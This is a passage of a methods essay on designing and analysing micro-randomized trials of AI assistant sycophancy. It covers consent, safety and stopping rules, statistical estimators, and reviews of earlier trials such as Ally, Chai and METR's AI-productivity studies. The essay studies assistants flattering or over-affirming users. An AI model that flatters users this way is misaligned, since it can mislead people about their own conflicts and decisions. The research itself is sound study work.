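The trial admits only adults and verifies their age rather than relying on a tick box. Screening excludes people with recent suicidal thoughts, psychosis or an abusive partner, and the availability rules exclude crises that arise during the trial. The team also excludes conversations about decisions that a later correction could not undo, such as stopping medication or leaving a job. Because of these exclusions, the trial can't measure how flattery affects the people it is most likely to harm.

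Each user can have at most six affirming conversations in total and two in a week. Without these limits, a user who raised a suitable conflict on all 40 of their chat days would have about 11 affirming conversations. Among users with ten randomized conversations, only about 3% would reach six by chance. Once a user reaches either limit, the system treats them as unavailable and gives them the default assistant, so the estimated effect applies only to users below both limits.

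Under the original schedule, the assistant also affirms distressed users more often than others, to collect more data on them. An ethics board might well reject this. Using the ordinary probability for everyone would yield less data on distressed users, but it would avoid exposing people to more flattery because they were upset.

**Monitoring and stopping.** A trained person reviews every safety alert the same day, and an independent board compares the treatments each week. The board also needs a stopping rule before the trial begins. With 780 users and no ceiling, the trial would have about 2,180 affirming and 2,180 neutral conversations. If signs of self-harm emerged later in 1% of all these conversations, about 22 would show them by the halfway point, split evenly between the two treatments if flattery made no difference.

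Many trials stop early only if a difference has a p-value below .001. That would require at least 19 of the 22 to be affirming conversations. For harm, a lower threshold is better. Stopping at 16 would wrongly halt about 3% of harmless trials at this check. Even so, if flattery doubled the risk, a rule this strict would stop the trial at the halfway point less than half the time. The calculation also assumes each conversation involves a different person. The board should therefore read every serious case and pause the trial if even one reply clearly encouraged someone to come to harm.

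Participants have one button that turns the experiment off for the day and another that ends their participation permanently. Pressing either one doesn't affect their access to the assistant or any payment they have already earned. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, and people used it only for technical problems. This is reassuring about obvious harm, but users who enjoy being flattered have no reason to press a button, so these buttons can't be relied on to reveal harm from flattery.

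Routine corrections wait until the debriefing at the end of the trial, because correcting participants immediately would interfere with the next morning's measurements. All participants get a weekly message reminding them that the assistant gets only one side of a quarrel and may have agreed with them too readily. If a reply seems likely to lead to serious harm, the team contacts the user at once and accepts the loss of data.

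At the end of the eight-week trial, each user receives a list of their randomized conversations and the treatment in each. *Tailored to you* (2026) sent a simpler message telling each participant, including those who had not finished, which of three conditions they had been in. Because the eight-week trial stores both versions of every reply, it can also show users the neutral answer next to the affirming one they received and correct any bad advice. Users then decide whether the researchers may keep their data. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants could either withdraw their data or keep a copy.

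The team tells users in the consent form who can read their conversations, how long the model's provider may keep them, and when the team would break confidentiality, for example if a user threatened someone. Software replaces names, addresses and workplaces before any researcher reads a transcript. The team deletes the text once it has the scores it needs, and does not use the conversations to train a model.

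Users may tell the assistant about people who never agreed to the study, such as a sister in a story about a forgotten birthday dinner. Under the Common Rule, the sister may count as a research subject if the records contain private information that identifies her, and the IRB would then have to decide whether to waive the requirement for her consent. The GDPR exempts a user's purely personal activities, but not the researchers' storage of the conversation. Removing the sister's name may not be enough, because the dinner and a few family details could identify her to anyone who knows the family. The team should therefore publish scores and invented examples rather than real transcripts.

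## Analysing the data without introducing bias

Random assignment doesn't protect a trial from a careless analysis. Suppose an assistant affirms distressed users with probability 0.8 and calm users with probability 0.2, and the two states are equally common. Without affirmation, mood the next morning averages 3 out of 10 for distressed users and 5 for calm ones. Affirmation adds 0.5 points in both states. A hundred conversations would then look like this:

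| User's state | Reply | Conversations | Mood next morning | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | Affirming | 40 | 3.5 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 50 |
| Distressed | Neutral | 10 | 3.0 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 50 |
| Calm | Affirming | 10 | 5.5 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 50 |
| Calm | Neutral | 40 | 5.0 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 50 |

An analyst who ignores the probabilities finds an average mood of (40 × 3.5 + 10 × 5.5) / 50 = 3.9 after affirming replies and (10 × 3 + 40 × 5) / 50 = 4.6 after neutral ones. Affirmation therefore seems to lower mood by 0.7 points, because four in five affirming replies went to distressed users.

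To correct this, the analyst gives each conversation a weight of one divided by the probability of the reply it received. The ten calm users who got an affirming reply had a 0.2 chance of getting one, so each counts five times. After weighting, each kind of reply has 50 distressed and 50 calm conversations. Mood averages (3.5 + 5.5) / 2 = 4.5 after affirming replies and (3 + 5) / 2 = 4 after neutral ones, which gives the true effect of +0.5.

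Adding distress to an ordinary regression would also work here, but only because affirmation helps both groups equally. Suppose instead that it adds 1 point for distressed users and nothing for calm ones, and that the probability of affirmation is 0.5 for distressed users and 0.1 for calm ones. The average effect is 0.5, but the regression gives 0.74 because it gives more weight to the state in which the probability was closer to 0.5. Boruvka and colleagues simulated a similar problem in which the true effect was −0.2. An unweighted regression that adjusted for a strong moderator gave −0.10 on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 78% of simulated trials.

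### Weighted and centred least squares

The standard method for MRTs, which Boruvka and colleagues developed, combines these weights with a regression. It chooses the values of α and β that minimize this sum over all users and decision points:

Σ I × W × [Y − Zα − (A − p̃)Sβ]²

- **Y**, **A**, **S** and **I** are, as before, the proximal outcome, the treatment (1 for affirming, 0 for neutral), the moderators and availability (1 or 0). Unavailable moments drop out because I is 0.
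- **Z** contains predictors of the outcome that the system recorded before the draw, such as the previous day's mood, and **α** contains their coefficients.
- **β** is the effect of treatment. For a single average effect, S is just the number 1.
- **p̃** is a reference probability that the analyst chooses, such as 0.5. It may depend on the moderators in S but on nothing else.
- **W** is the weight, p̃ / p after an affirming reply and (1 − p̃) / (1 − p) after a neutral one, where p is the probability of affirmation that the trial used at that moment.

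With p̃ set to 0.5, the weights in the example are 0.625 and 2.5, which are half the weights in the table and so give the same answer. If the probability is constant or depends only on the moderators in S, the analyst can set p̃ equal to p, which makes all the weights 1.

Subtracting p̃ from A is called *centring*, and it protects the estimated effect from a poor model of the baseline outcome. Suppose the analyst leaves out distress and gives everyone a baseline of 4.25. This baseline is a point too high for distressed users and a point too low for calm ones, but the estimated effect is still exactly +0.5. After weighting, A − p̃ is +0.5 half the time and −0.5 half the time, whatever state the user is in, so the errors in the baseline cancel. This matters in a trial of an assistant because nobody can correctly model how months of chat history affect someone's mood. Including good predictors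 in the baseline still reduces noise, but *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* advises against interpreting their coefficients.

The estimate is not protected in the same way against errors in the model of the effect. If the effect fades and the analyst assumes it is constant, the estimate is an average over the trial. Lin and Qian show that with a constant p̃, periods when more users are available count for more in this average. When Boruvka and colleagues let p̃ depend on a moderator that they had left out of the effect model, they estimated an effect of −0.2 as −0.14.

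The standard errors have to allow for dependence between a user's conversations. Software does this by *clustering*, which means adding up each user's contributions to the estimate and measuring how much these totals vary between users. Clustering also accounts for lasting differences in how people respond to affirmation.

With few users, clustered standard errors tend to be too small. For trials with 50 or fewer people, Boruvka and colleagues enlarge each person's residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted outcomes, to offset how closely the model has fitted that person's data. They also use a t distribution instead of a normal one. HeartSteps had 37 people, and its model had three coefficients, one for the effect and two for the baseline, which left 34 degrees of freedom. An estimate therefore had to be 2.03 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, instead of 1.96.

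An analyst can run this analysis in ordinary statistical software for *generalized estimating equations* (GEE), a regression method for repeated measurements. The analyst enters I × W as the weights and Z and (A − p̃)S as the predictors, chooses independent errors, and asks for robust standard errors. The R package MRTAnalysis has a function for this, though small trials need one that includes the correction.

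### When mixed models mislead

Many psychologists would analyse repeated mood ratings with a *mixed model*, which gives each user their own average mood and often their own response to treatment. Others would use GEE with correlated errors, which assumes, for example, that a user who is unexpectedly cheerful one morning will probably be unexpectedly cheerful the next morning too. Both methods use one day's data to help interpret another's. In an MRT this can bias the estimated effect, even if the randomization probability never changes.

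Suppose the analysis adjusts for how distressed the user sounds at the start of each conversation. A regression with correlated errors combines Tuesday evening's distress with the part of Tuesday morning's mood that it couldn't predict from Monday's conversation. This works only if the two are unrelated, but someone who woke up in an unexpectedly good mood will probably sound less distressed that evening.

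Boruvka and colleagues simulated trials with 30 people, 30 decision points and a constant treatment probability of 0.5, in which each treatment affected the next covariate. Their method recovered the true effect of −0.2 when it assumed independent errors. When it assumed correlated errors, the estimate averaged −0.13, and only 66% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. The analysis can assume independent errors even when the data are dependent, because the clustered standard errors account for the dependence.

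A mixed model can estimate an average effect without bias if users are always available, the probability of treatment is constant, and the model includes only covariates that earlier treatments and outcomes can't change, such as age, the date or the weather. Few trials of AI assistants meet these conditions, because earlier replies can affect when users come back and what they write.

Unlike weighted and centred least squares, mixed models can predict the effect for each person, which would help to find the users whom flattery harms. *Linear mixed models with endogenous covariates* (Qian, Klasnja and Murphy, 2019) explains that standard software gives valid person-specific effects under the further assumption that a person's unmeasured traits influence a covariate only through that person's recorded history. The previous morning's mood meets this condition because it is part of the history.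 How distressed a message sounds probably doesn't, because a lonely user may sound distressed for reasons that no earlier record captures.

When Qian and colleagues broke this assumption in simulations with ten observations per person, 95% confidence intervals for a moderator's coefficient contained the true value 73% of the time with 30 people and 36% with 200, because adding people narrowed the intervals without reducing the bias. A sensible plan is to use weighted and centred least squares for the main result and a mixed model to explore individual differences.

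### Yes-or-no outcomes, several versions and moderators

Lin and Qian's method for yes-or-no outcomes estimates the ratio of the two probabilities. It keeps the weights and the centring, so a wrong baseline model does not bias this estimate either. *Robust Estimation of Moderated Causal Excursion Odds Ratio in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2025) instead offers two estimators for the odds ratio. One is for trials where the randomization depends only on covariates chosen in advance, and the other also allows it to depend on variables outside the chosen moderators.

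Readers can easily confuse an odds ratio with a ratio of probabilities. If 80% of users try to make up after a neutral reply and 68% after an affirming one, the ratio of probabilities is 0.85. The odds are 4 to 1 and 2.125 to 1, so the odds ratio is 0.53, which looks as if affirmation had halved the attempts. Reporting both percentages next to either ratio prevents this confusion.

With several versions of a treatment, each active version gets its own term, centred on its own reference probability. The weights are still needed, as the fictional eight-week trial shows. In its original design, distressed users get affirming replies more often than other users do, and default replies less often. With eight ordinary and two distressed conversations per user, 29% of the affirming conversations involve distress, but only 9% of the default ones do. If distressed users' mood is 2 points lower, an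 unweighted comparison would make affirming replies look about 0.4 points worse than default replies, even if both had the same effect. The comparison between affirming and neutral replies would not have this error, because the two are equally likely whether or not the user is distressed.

To test a moderator, the analyst adds it to both S and Z and tests the difference between the effects. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* estimates that walking suggestions in HeartSteps raised the step count by about 53% when people were at home or work and by about 5% elsewhere (p = .049 for the difference). Location did not detectably change the effect of suggestions to get up and move, and an evening planning prompt did not detectably change the effect of suggestions overall. One result just under .05 among several such tests is weak evidence. The HeartSteps team treated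 it as an early indication and built location into the algorithm for a second trial, which seems appropriate.

### Missing answers

The simplest way to handle missing outcomes is to drop them. Another is to fill them in, as the original HeartSteps analysis did when it treated missing step counts as zero, but this can introduce bias. In an assistant trial, the equivalent would be to count an unanswered survey as "did not try to make up". Suppose 20% of users try to make up after either kind of reply, but 80% answer the survey after a neutral reply and 70% after an affirming one. Filling in "no" would give rates of 16% and 14%, so affirmation would seem to discourage people from making up.

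Yu and Qian propose using two models, one for the chance that a user answers and one for the outcome. The analysis gives more weight to answers from the kinds of user who seldom respond, and uses the outcome model to correct errors in the weighting. If either model is correct, the estimated effect is right in large samples.

In the earlier example, users in a low mood were less likely to answer after a challenging reply, so the recorded average was 5.7 instead of 5. If the users' opening messages reveal their moods, we can restore the average to 5 by weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate, which is 1 / 0.4 for users in a low mood and 1 / 0.8 for the others. Weighting can't correct the average if nothing in the record distinguishes the two groups. Yu and Qian leave that harder case to future work, along with missing covariates and missing treatment records.

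Most conclusions from the HeartSteps data stayed the same across five ways of handling the 9.4% of step counts that were missing. But the finding that suggestions worked better on weekdays was statistically significant with four of the methods and not with the fifth, which replaced missing counts with zeros. A trial of an AI assistant could easily be missing a quarter of its answers, which would make the choice of method more important.

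Researchers should therefore also report how far the missing answers would have to differ from what the analysis assumed to overturn the result. If a quarter of answers are missing after each kind of reply, an estimated effect of +0.2 would disappear if the users who didn't answer after an affirming reply averaged 0.8 points lower in mood than assumed. Readers can then judge whether that is plausible.

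### Adjusting for what the treatment changed

Affirmation may lengthen conversations, and any extra length is part of its effect. Adjusting for length changes the question to whether affirmation would matter if conversations were equally long, and random assignment no longer guarantees a correct answer.

Suppose affirmation has no effect on mood. Half of the users are brooders, whose mood averages 4 the next morning, and the other half average 6. After a neutral reply, only the brooders go on to have a long conversation, while after an affirming reply everyone does. Average mood after long conversations is therefore 5 with affirmation and 4 without it. A regression that adjusts for conversation length would estimate that affirmation raises mood by one point.

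The same problem arises if analysts drop very short conversations, or adjust for the tone of the user's later messages, how much the user liked the reply, or whether the user came back the next day. Z and S should contain only information from before the draw. A team that wants to know the effect of affirmation in conversations of a fixed length should fix the length in the trial, for example by ending every conversation after ten turns.

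The team can also use pre-draw variables to check the randomization. If the probability is constant, the share of users who were distressed before the draw should be about the same for affirming and neutral draws, and a large difference suggests a software fault. If the probability varies, the team should run this check separately for each probability.

### Other users and model updates

These methods assume that one user's treatment doesn't affect another user's outcome. Suppose two sisters both use the assistant, and affirming one raises her mood by 0.5 points but makes her colder towards the other, whose mood falls by 0.5. A trial that randomizes them separately would estimate an effect of +0.5, although affirming both sisters would leave their average mood unchanged.

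If researchers know which users are connected, they can treat each family or couple as a cluster. *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in the Presence of Cluster-Level Treatment Effect* (2021) extends weighted and centred least squares to estimate both the direct effect of a person's own treatment and the indirect effect of someone else's. The standard errors must then reflect the number of clusters, not the number of people. Clustering doesn't help if the company retrains the assistant on participants' ratings during the trial, because that connects all the users.

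Updating the model mid-trial doesn't by itself bias the comparison between affirming and neutral replies, provided that replies are still randomized with known probabilities and the analysis uses those probabilities. However, the estimate then averages the effects under the two models. If affirmation raises mood by 0.4 points with the old model and lowers it by 0.2 with the new one, an update at the halfway point produces an average effect of +0.1 points, which doesn't describe either model.

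The plan should therefore include the model version as a moderator. Even then, the effect of affirmation might differ between versions because users had grown tired of it by the time the update came. If the company can delay the update for a randomly chosen half of the users, the team can tell whether the update or fatigue caused the difference. An update to only the default replies changes every comparison with the default but not the one between affirming and neutral replies, apart from any carryover from earlier default replies.

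### A checklist for planning and reading a trial

A team can use the same questions to preregister its analysis, which means committing to it before seeing the results, or to assess someone else's paper. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* is a good paper to try them on. Psychotherapy students practised with simulated patients, and after each session the system randomly assigned them one of four review activities. The activities differed in whether they included AI feedback and whether they asked the student to reflect on the whole session or on particular remarks.

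| Question | What to fix in advance | What the therapy-practice trial reports |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparison? | Both treatments, the main outcome and the number of tests | Feedback plus reflection on remarks, against no feedback plus reflection on the session: +1.29 points in perceived usefulness on a 7-point scale (95% interval 0.29 to 2.29) |
| Averaged over whom? | Who can join, the availability rules, and whether people or conversations count equally | 25 doctoral students, over sessions that they started themselves; each had between 1 and 14 randomizations |
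| At what treatment history? | The probabilities, any limits on exposure, and what the assistant remembers | A probability of 0.25 for each activity throughout, so students had received feedback after about half of their earlier sessions |
| How much is missing? | The method for missing answers and the sensitivity analysis | Ratings for 91 of 171 sessions |
| Which covariates and standard errors? | A list of pre-draw variables, clustering by person and any small-sample correction | A weighted and centred analysis for several treatments |
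| What changed during the trial? | Model versions and a plan for updates and faults | A dated version of the model that played the patients, and a software fault in the reflection prompts |

The fault sometimes stopped the prompt for reflecting on the whole session from appearing, and it affected 48% of decision points in the reference condition. The researchers coded those sessions as unavailable. But availability should be determined before randomization, and this fault could occur only after randomization had assigned that kind of reflection. Removing the sessions is harmless only if the fault occurred at random. The researchers also ran the analysis with every session counted as available. This is a useful check, but it includes sessions where students never saw the assigned prompt.

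The missing ratings are at least as serious a problem. The lower end of the confidence interval would reach zero if students who gave no rating after the best-rated activity had found it only about 0.6 points less useful than the analysis assumed. This figure assumes that each condition was missing about the same share of ratings.

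## Trials that have already randomized AI systems repeatedly

As of 6 December 2026, arXiv and PubMed appeared to contain no micro-randomized trial of sycophancy in a general-purpose assistant. Nobody seems to have published one on refusals either, though this is less certain because a trial that describes refusals in other words would be easy to miss. A company could also have run such a trial without publishing it.

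Researchers have repeatedly randomized a walking coach's prompts, the method used to write a motivational message, the feedback a trainee therapist gets, the model behind each chatbot reply, and permission to use AI at work. Not all of these researchers call their studies MRTs, but the problems they ran into would also affect a trial of sycophancy.

### Ally, a scripted walking coach

Late in 2017, 274 customers of a Swiss health insurer installed Ally, an app with a chatbot that coached them to walk more. The chatbot followed a script, and users chose their answers from a menu. Kramer, Künzler and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Intervention Components and Exploring States of Receptivity for a Smartphone App*, explain that they randomized three treatments on three timescales:

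- **Once, at the start.** Participants got one Swiss franc for every day they met their step goal, or the franc went to charity, or there was no reward.
- **Every Sunday for six weeks.** The chatbot helped participants plan walks, helped them plan for obstacles such as tiredness, or did neither.
- **On the other 36 days.** The chatbot either sent nothing or sent a prompt that compared the participant's steps with the day's goal and estimated how many more minutes they needed to walk.

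Kramer, Künzler and colleagues (2020) report in *Which Components of a Smartphone Walking App Help Users* that cash made people 8.1% more likely to meet their goal (95% interval 2.1 to 14.1). Planning walks helped by 5.8%, but only among people who had no reward. The daily prompts had no detectable effect, but few participants engaged with them and 30% stopped using the app, so the trial provides little evidence about how prompts affect people who read them.

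Ally's software required the time of every dialogue in advance, so the researchers drew each participant's whole schedule at enrolment, with 18 prompts spread at random over the 36 days. The probability of a prompt on a given day therefore depended on how many the participant had already received. A participant who had received 18 by day 30 had no chance of another, while one who had received 12 was certain to get one on each of the last six days. If the effects of prompts carry over to later days, an analyst who assumes a constant probability of 0.5 will slightly confuse the effect of today's prompt with the effects of earlier ones. Randomizing each day separately avoids this problem. A trial of a chat assistant has to randomize each occasion separately anyway, because nobody knows in advance when users will write.

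### Five ways to write a daily message

By 2025, researchers could randomize the text itself. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, 93 people enrolled and 54 took part actively, most of them young adults at a university. Each day for 28 days, participants rated their mood, stress and confidence and wrote a few sentences about their day. The system then picked one of five methods, each with probability 0.2, to produce a message encouraging them to exercise. The message could describe the benefits of exercise or the harms of inactivity, compare participants with others, or ask them to review their own activity.

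| Method | What chooses the type of message | What the participant reads | Messages rated | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random template | A random draw | A fixed text | 181 | 2.62 |
| Bandit template | A bandit algorithm that learns from ratings | A fixed text | 191 | 2.76 |
| Language model | GPT-4 Turbo | A text by GPT-4 Turbo | 188 | 3.79 |
| Language model with history | GPT-4 Turbo, given recent messages and ratings | A text by GPT-4 Turbo | 198 | 3.89 |
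| Hybrid | A bandit algorithm | A text by GPT-4 Turbo | 183 | 3.79 |

People clearly preferred the messages from GPT-4 Turbo, by about a point, but it's less clear why. These messages were longer than the templates and, unlike the templates, responded to what the participant had just written. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses this trial's data and adds interviews with nine participants, one of whom complained, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." The ratings may therefore reflect annoyance at confiding in a program and getting a stock reply more than the value of a language model. A template that repeated one detail from the participant's text would have been a better comparison.

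The interviews also included a small test of disclosure, in which participants ranked ten messages they had received, two from each method, before and after the researchers explained how each method worked. Messages from the plain language model fell from an average rank of 3.5 to 4.1, and bandit templates rose from 7.2 to 6.6. Nine people are too few to establish much, but the shift supports the worry that labelling an assistant's replies changes how people react to them.

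The analysis has two of the problems described in the previous section. First, it adjusts for the type of message, which each method chose *after* the random draw. The plain language model and the hybrid had the same average rating, 3.79, but after the adjustment the hybrid looked 0.2 points better (p = .117). Hofer and colleagues report that the plain language model described the benefits of exercise in 60–70% of its messages, which was the type people liked best. The bandit spread its choices more evenly, so the hybrid sent more of the types that people disliked. Adjusting for type removes this disadvantage, even though choosing the type is part of the method.

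Second, all participants shared the same bandit algorithms, so one person's ratings could change the messages another person received. The average for the bandit templates also combines early days, when the algorithm had almost no ratings to learn from, with later days, when it had learned from some.

The comparison between types of message needs even more caution. Messages about the benefits of exercise averaged 3.74, and messages about the costs of inactivity averaged 2.93. Only the random-template method chose the type at random. The other methods used an algorithm to choose it, and the language model chose benefits more often than any other type, so the average for benefits messages partly reflects the popularity of the model's writing. In the researchers' adjusted analysis, the gap shrinks from 0.81 to 0.53 points.

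These results don't show that anyone exercised more, because the main outcome was how much people liked each message and the researchers did not use step counts. The researchers also gave participants a questionnaire about their motivation before and after the study, but they could match both sets of answers for only 28 people, and no change remained significant after correction for the number of questions. Even a clear change would not have helped to choose between the five methods, because everyone had received a mixture of them.

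*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026), another study from the same Salzburg institute, resembles an MRT but isn't one. Its 90 participants each recalled five moments from the past week. For each moment, eight setups of GPT-4o decided whether a message would have been appropriate and, if so, wrote one. Four of the setups were given the person's personality traits. Participants then rated the messages in random order.

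Tailoring a message to someone's personality made no detectable difference to how they rated it. However, people who saw a larger share of tailored messages rated all their messages higher on qualities such as relevance and professionalism. The researchers suggest that this kind of personalization may work through repeated exposure. If sycophancy works the same way, an MRT that compared single replies could miss its effect. But the evidence is weak, because the share varied only from 40% to 57% and depended on when the model decided to send a message, not on random assignment. Participants were also judging messages for remembered moments, so they had no exposure over time. Randomizing people once to a high or low share, as suggested earlier for affirmation, would test the idea properly.

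### Feedback for trainee therapists

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, the example in the checklist above, randomized what happened after a conversation with an AI. For five weeks of a graduate course, 25 students practised by speaking aloud with simulated patients, such as a court-mandated client who doubted that therapy had helped. The median student was randomized seven times.

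In the most elaborate of the four review activities, students saw one of their own remarks next to an alternative written by a language model that gives feedback on counselling. They described the differences, considered how the patient might have responded to the alternative, and wrote what they would say now. The other three activities left out the AI feedback, the focus on particular remarks, or both.

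Students then rated whether the practice had been valuable for their development and whether it had given them useful insights. The table shows the average of the two ratings.

| Review activity | Perceived learning (1 to 7) | Difference from the reference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole session, no feedback | 4.61 | Reference |
| Whole session, AI feedback | 4.66 | +0.05 (−0.91 to 1.02) |
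| Particular remarks, no feedback | 4.06 | −0.55 (−2.18 to 1.08) |
| Particular remarks, AI feedback | 5.90 | +1.29 (0.29 to 2.29) |

AI feedback made almost no difference when students reflected on the whole session, but it raised their ratings by 1.84 points when they reflected on particular remarks. The abstract states that combining AI feedback with reflection on particular remarks significantly outperformed all the other activities, but the main results include only a comparison with the reference and no interval for the 1.84.

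That comparison would be especially useful because it avoids the software fault, which affected only the two whole-session activities. When the researchers counted every session as available, the gain over the reference fell from 1.29 to 1.00 (0.32 to 1.67), so the fault alone probably doesn't explain the result.

The missing ratings are a more serious problem. The 91 ratings would be about 23 per activity if spread evenly. Many students also skipped the activities. They wrote something after 16 of the 88 sessions where they were asked about particular remarks, and after one of the 48 where they were asked about the whole session. If students who reflected were also more likely to give a rating, the averages mostly describe the keenest students. In the final survey, only ten of the 25 students said they had received the best-rated activity, although a student with seven draws had an 87% chance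 of drawing it at least once.

The trial also measured skill, using classifiers to score the transcript of each student's next session for good use of empathy, reflections and questions, and for suggestions that needed improvement. After the best-rated activity, the score for good questions fell by 0.129 (95% interval −0.25 to −0.01). The researchers suggest that students were trying out other approaches in response to the feedback. Chance could also explain the drop, because the trial compared three activities with the reference on four skills, which makes 12 tests. If no activity had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still be significant 46% of the time. The scores also exist only for students who practised again, and the review activity might have influenced who did.

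A fair reading is that students liked the combination best and that there's no evidence it made them better therapists.

The researchers also measured a distal outcome with a questionnaire about students' confidence in their counselling skills. The whole class answered it in weeks 1 and 5, when the instructor set aside time for it. In week 10, students received it by email during exams, and no more than ten replied. An MRT can collect outcomes automatically for weeks and still get too few responses to a final questionnaire.

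The consent arrangements worked better. The researchers visited the class, handed out an information sheet and explained that different students would get different activities. This disclosure was enough because no activity was deceptive and knowing that the activities varied did little to spoil the comparison.

### A random model for every reply

The largest experiment of this kind ran on Chai, an entertainment chat app. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, gave some new users a "blended" chatbot. For each reply, the system picked one of three small language models at random, with equal probability. The chosen model received the whole chat as input, including the other models' replies.

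This is the randomization that an MRT of single replies needs, but the researchers didn't analyse it that way. They compared the blended group with other groups of new users, each given one model throughout. After 20 days, the blended chatbot had kept more of its users, and held their attention for longer, than any of the three models alone or the much larger GPT-3.5. These comparisons are between people, so they show the effect of a policy. The researchers could also have estimated the effect of a reply, since the necessary data must have existed. They could have compared how often users wrote back, how much they wrote, or how often they asked for a new version after a reply from each model.

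The result does illustrate why the two effects can have opposite signs. Each of the three models did worse alone than the blend did. Even if an analysis of single replies had shown that one model did best within the blend, using that model for every reply would have been worse than keeping the blend. The models may have made up for one another's weaknesses, or users may have enjoyed the variety. Similarly, the invented users described earlier were in the best mood when the assistant affirmed them about half the time.

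The ranking could also change with time. Vicuna, one of the three models, lost more users than the blend at first but then kept the rest better. Lu and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to catch up, and the test lasted 30 days.

The paper gives the size of each group as 5,000 users in one place and at least 10,000 in another, and its summary of the results has no margins of error. It doesn't mention consent. The outcomes were return visits and time spent in the app, so the paper provides no evidence on whether the blended chatbot benefited users.

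### Permission to use AI, task by task

Two trials by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, randomized access to AI instead of its behaviour. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI tools.

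The programmers defined the tasks before the draw, so AI could change how long a task took but not what counted as one. This was a good decision, because earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, and AI can increase both without getting more done, for instance by writing longer code.

The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). If the researchers had instead asked the programmers after each task how much AI had helped, they would probably have concluded that it saved time. Speed is concrete and the programmers knew the work well, so there is little reason to expect people to judge more accurately whether an assistant has improved their relationships.

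The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025. In August of that year, METR began a larger trial to see how the effect was changing, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original programmers took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably greater.

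The design had begun to fail because people had come to depend on AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without it. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

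Suppose, for example, that every task takes two hours without AI, and that AI halves the time for half of the tasks but makes no difference to the rest. Overall, AI saves 25% of the time. If programmers submit only the tasks for which AI makes no difference, the trial will find no saving. This is correct for the tasks in the trial, but not for programmers' work as a whole.

Some programmers also failed to finish tasks after the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of theirs. This is more serious because it biases the comparison even among the submitted tasks. If people give up on the slowest tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining tasks without AI look quick and AI looks less useful than it is. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so it was hard to tell how much time any one task took.

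The same thing could easily happen in a trial of sycophancy. Participants who know that their assistant will sometimes challenge them, and who don't want that, can take a conflict to another chatbot. The trial would then include only the conflicts on which people were willing to hear another view. The team should therefore ask participants each week whether they discussed any conflicts elsewhere, and why. Participants at least can't choose a conflict to suit the result of the draw, because they can't see it before they write.

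METR is considering several other designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay might persuade people to submit all their tasks. Giving everyone a fixed set of tasks would remove the choice of which tasks to submit, but would make the experiment less realistic. Randomizing each programmer once, to use AI for everything or for nothing, would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But even more people would then refuse to take part, and the trial would have less statistical power.

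### How the trials compare

| Trial | Unit and number of randomizations | What varied | Main outcome | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, 2017 | The day (36 per person) and the week (6 per person), plus one draw at the start | Prompts, planning help and rewards | Whether people met their step goal | Volunteers who didn't know the details of the treatments |
| Chai, published in 2024 | Every reply in the blended group; total not given | Which model wrote the reply | Return visits and time in the app, compared between groups | Not mentioned in the paper |
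| METR's first trial, 2025 | The task; 246 in total, about 15 per person | Permission to use AI | Working time | Paid volunteers who knew each assignment |
| METR's second trial, from August 2025 | The task; more than 800 in total | Permission to use AI | Working time | Paid volunteers who knew each assignment |
| Daily exercise messages | The day; up to 28 per person, 941 rated messages in total | How the system chose and wrote the message | How much people liked the message | Informed consent, without knowing which method wrote a message |
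| Therapy practice, published in 2026 | The practice session; 171 in total, 1 to 14 per person | AI feedback and the type of reflection | Perceived learning | Information sheet; students knew that activities would vary |

Ally and METR's trials measured what people did. The two trials that varied a language model's messages or feedback relied mainly on people's opinions of those messages or that feedback, and Chai measured how long people stayed. None of the six had wellbeing or a decision in someone's private life as its main outcome. The planned 12-week MRT of the mental-health app Wysa, for people with chronic pain, would come closer to measuring such outcomes.

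The closest study to an MRT of sycophancy is the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which each participant had the same kind of assistant for all 12 conversations. For each conversation, participants picked a topic from a list of 16 and exchanged at least seven turns with the assistant. Randomizing the kind of assistant again before each conversation would have made this an MRT with 12 decision points per person.

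By the sample size formula above, 393 people who completed every conversation would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two of three equally likely assistants, if everyone responds the same way. The researchers supplied the topics, so participants couldn't hold back their most sensitive quarrels the way METR's programmers held back tasks. Participants could still skip a conversation, but 84% of those with an AI assistant completed all 12.

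## Slow and cumulative effects, and the designs that can detect them

If Ibrahim and colleagues had re-randomized the type of assistant before each conversation, they would have measured more precisely how people feel after a chat. But they would have been much less likely to find that people with a sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their social lives. Every participant would have used about the same mix of assistants, leaving no group with three weeks of sycophancy to compare with a group that had none.

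### How re-randomizing hides a gradual loss

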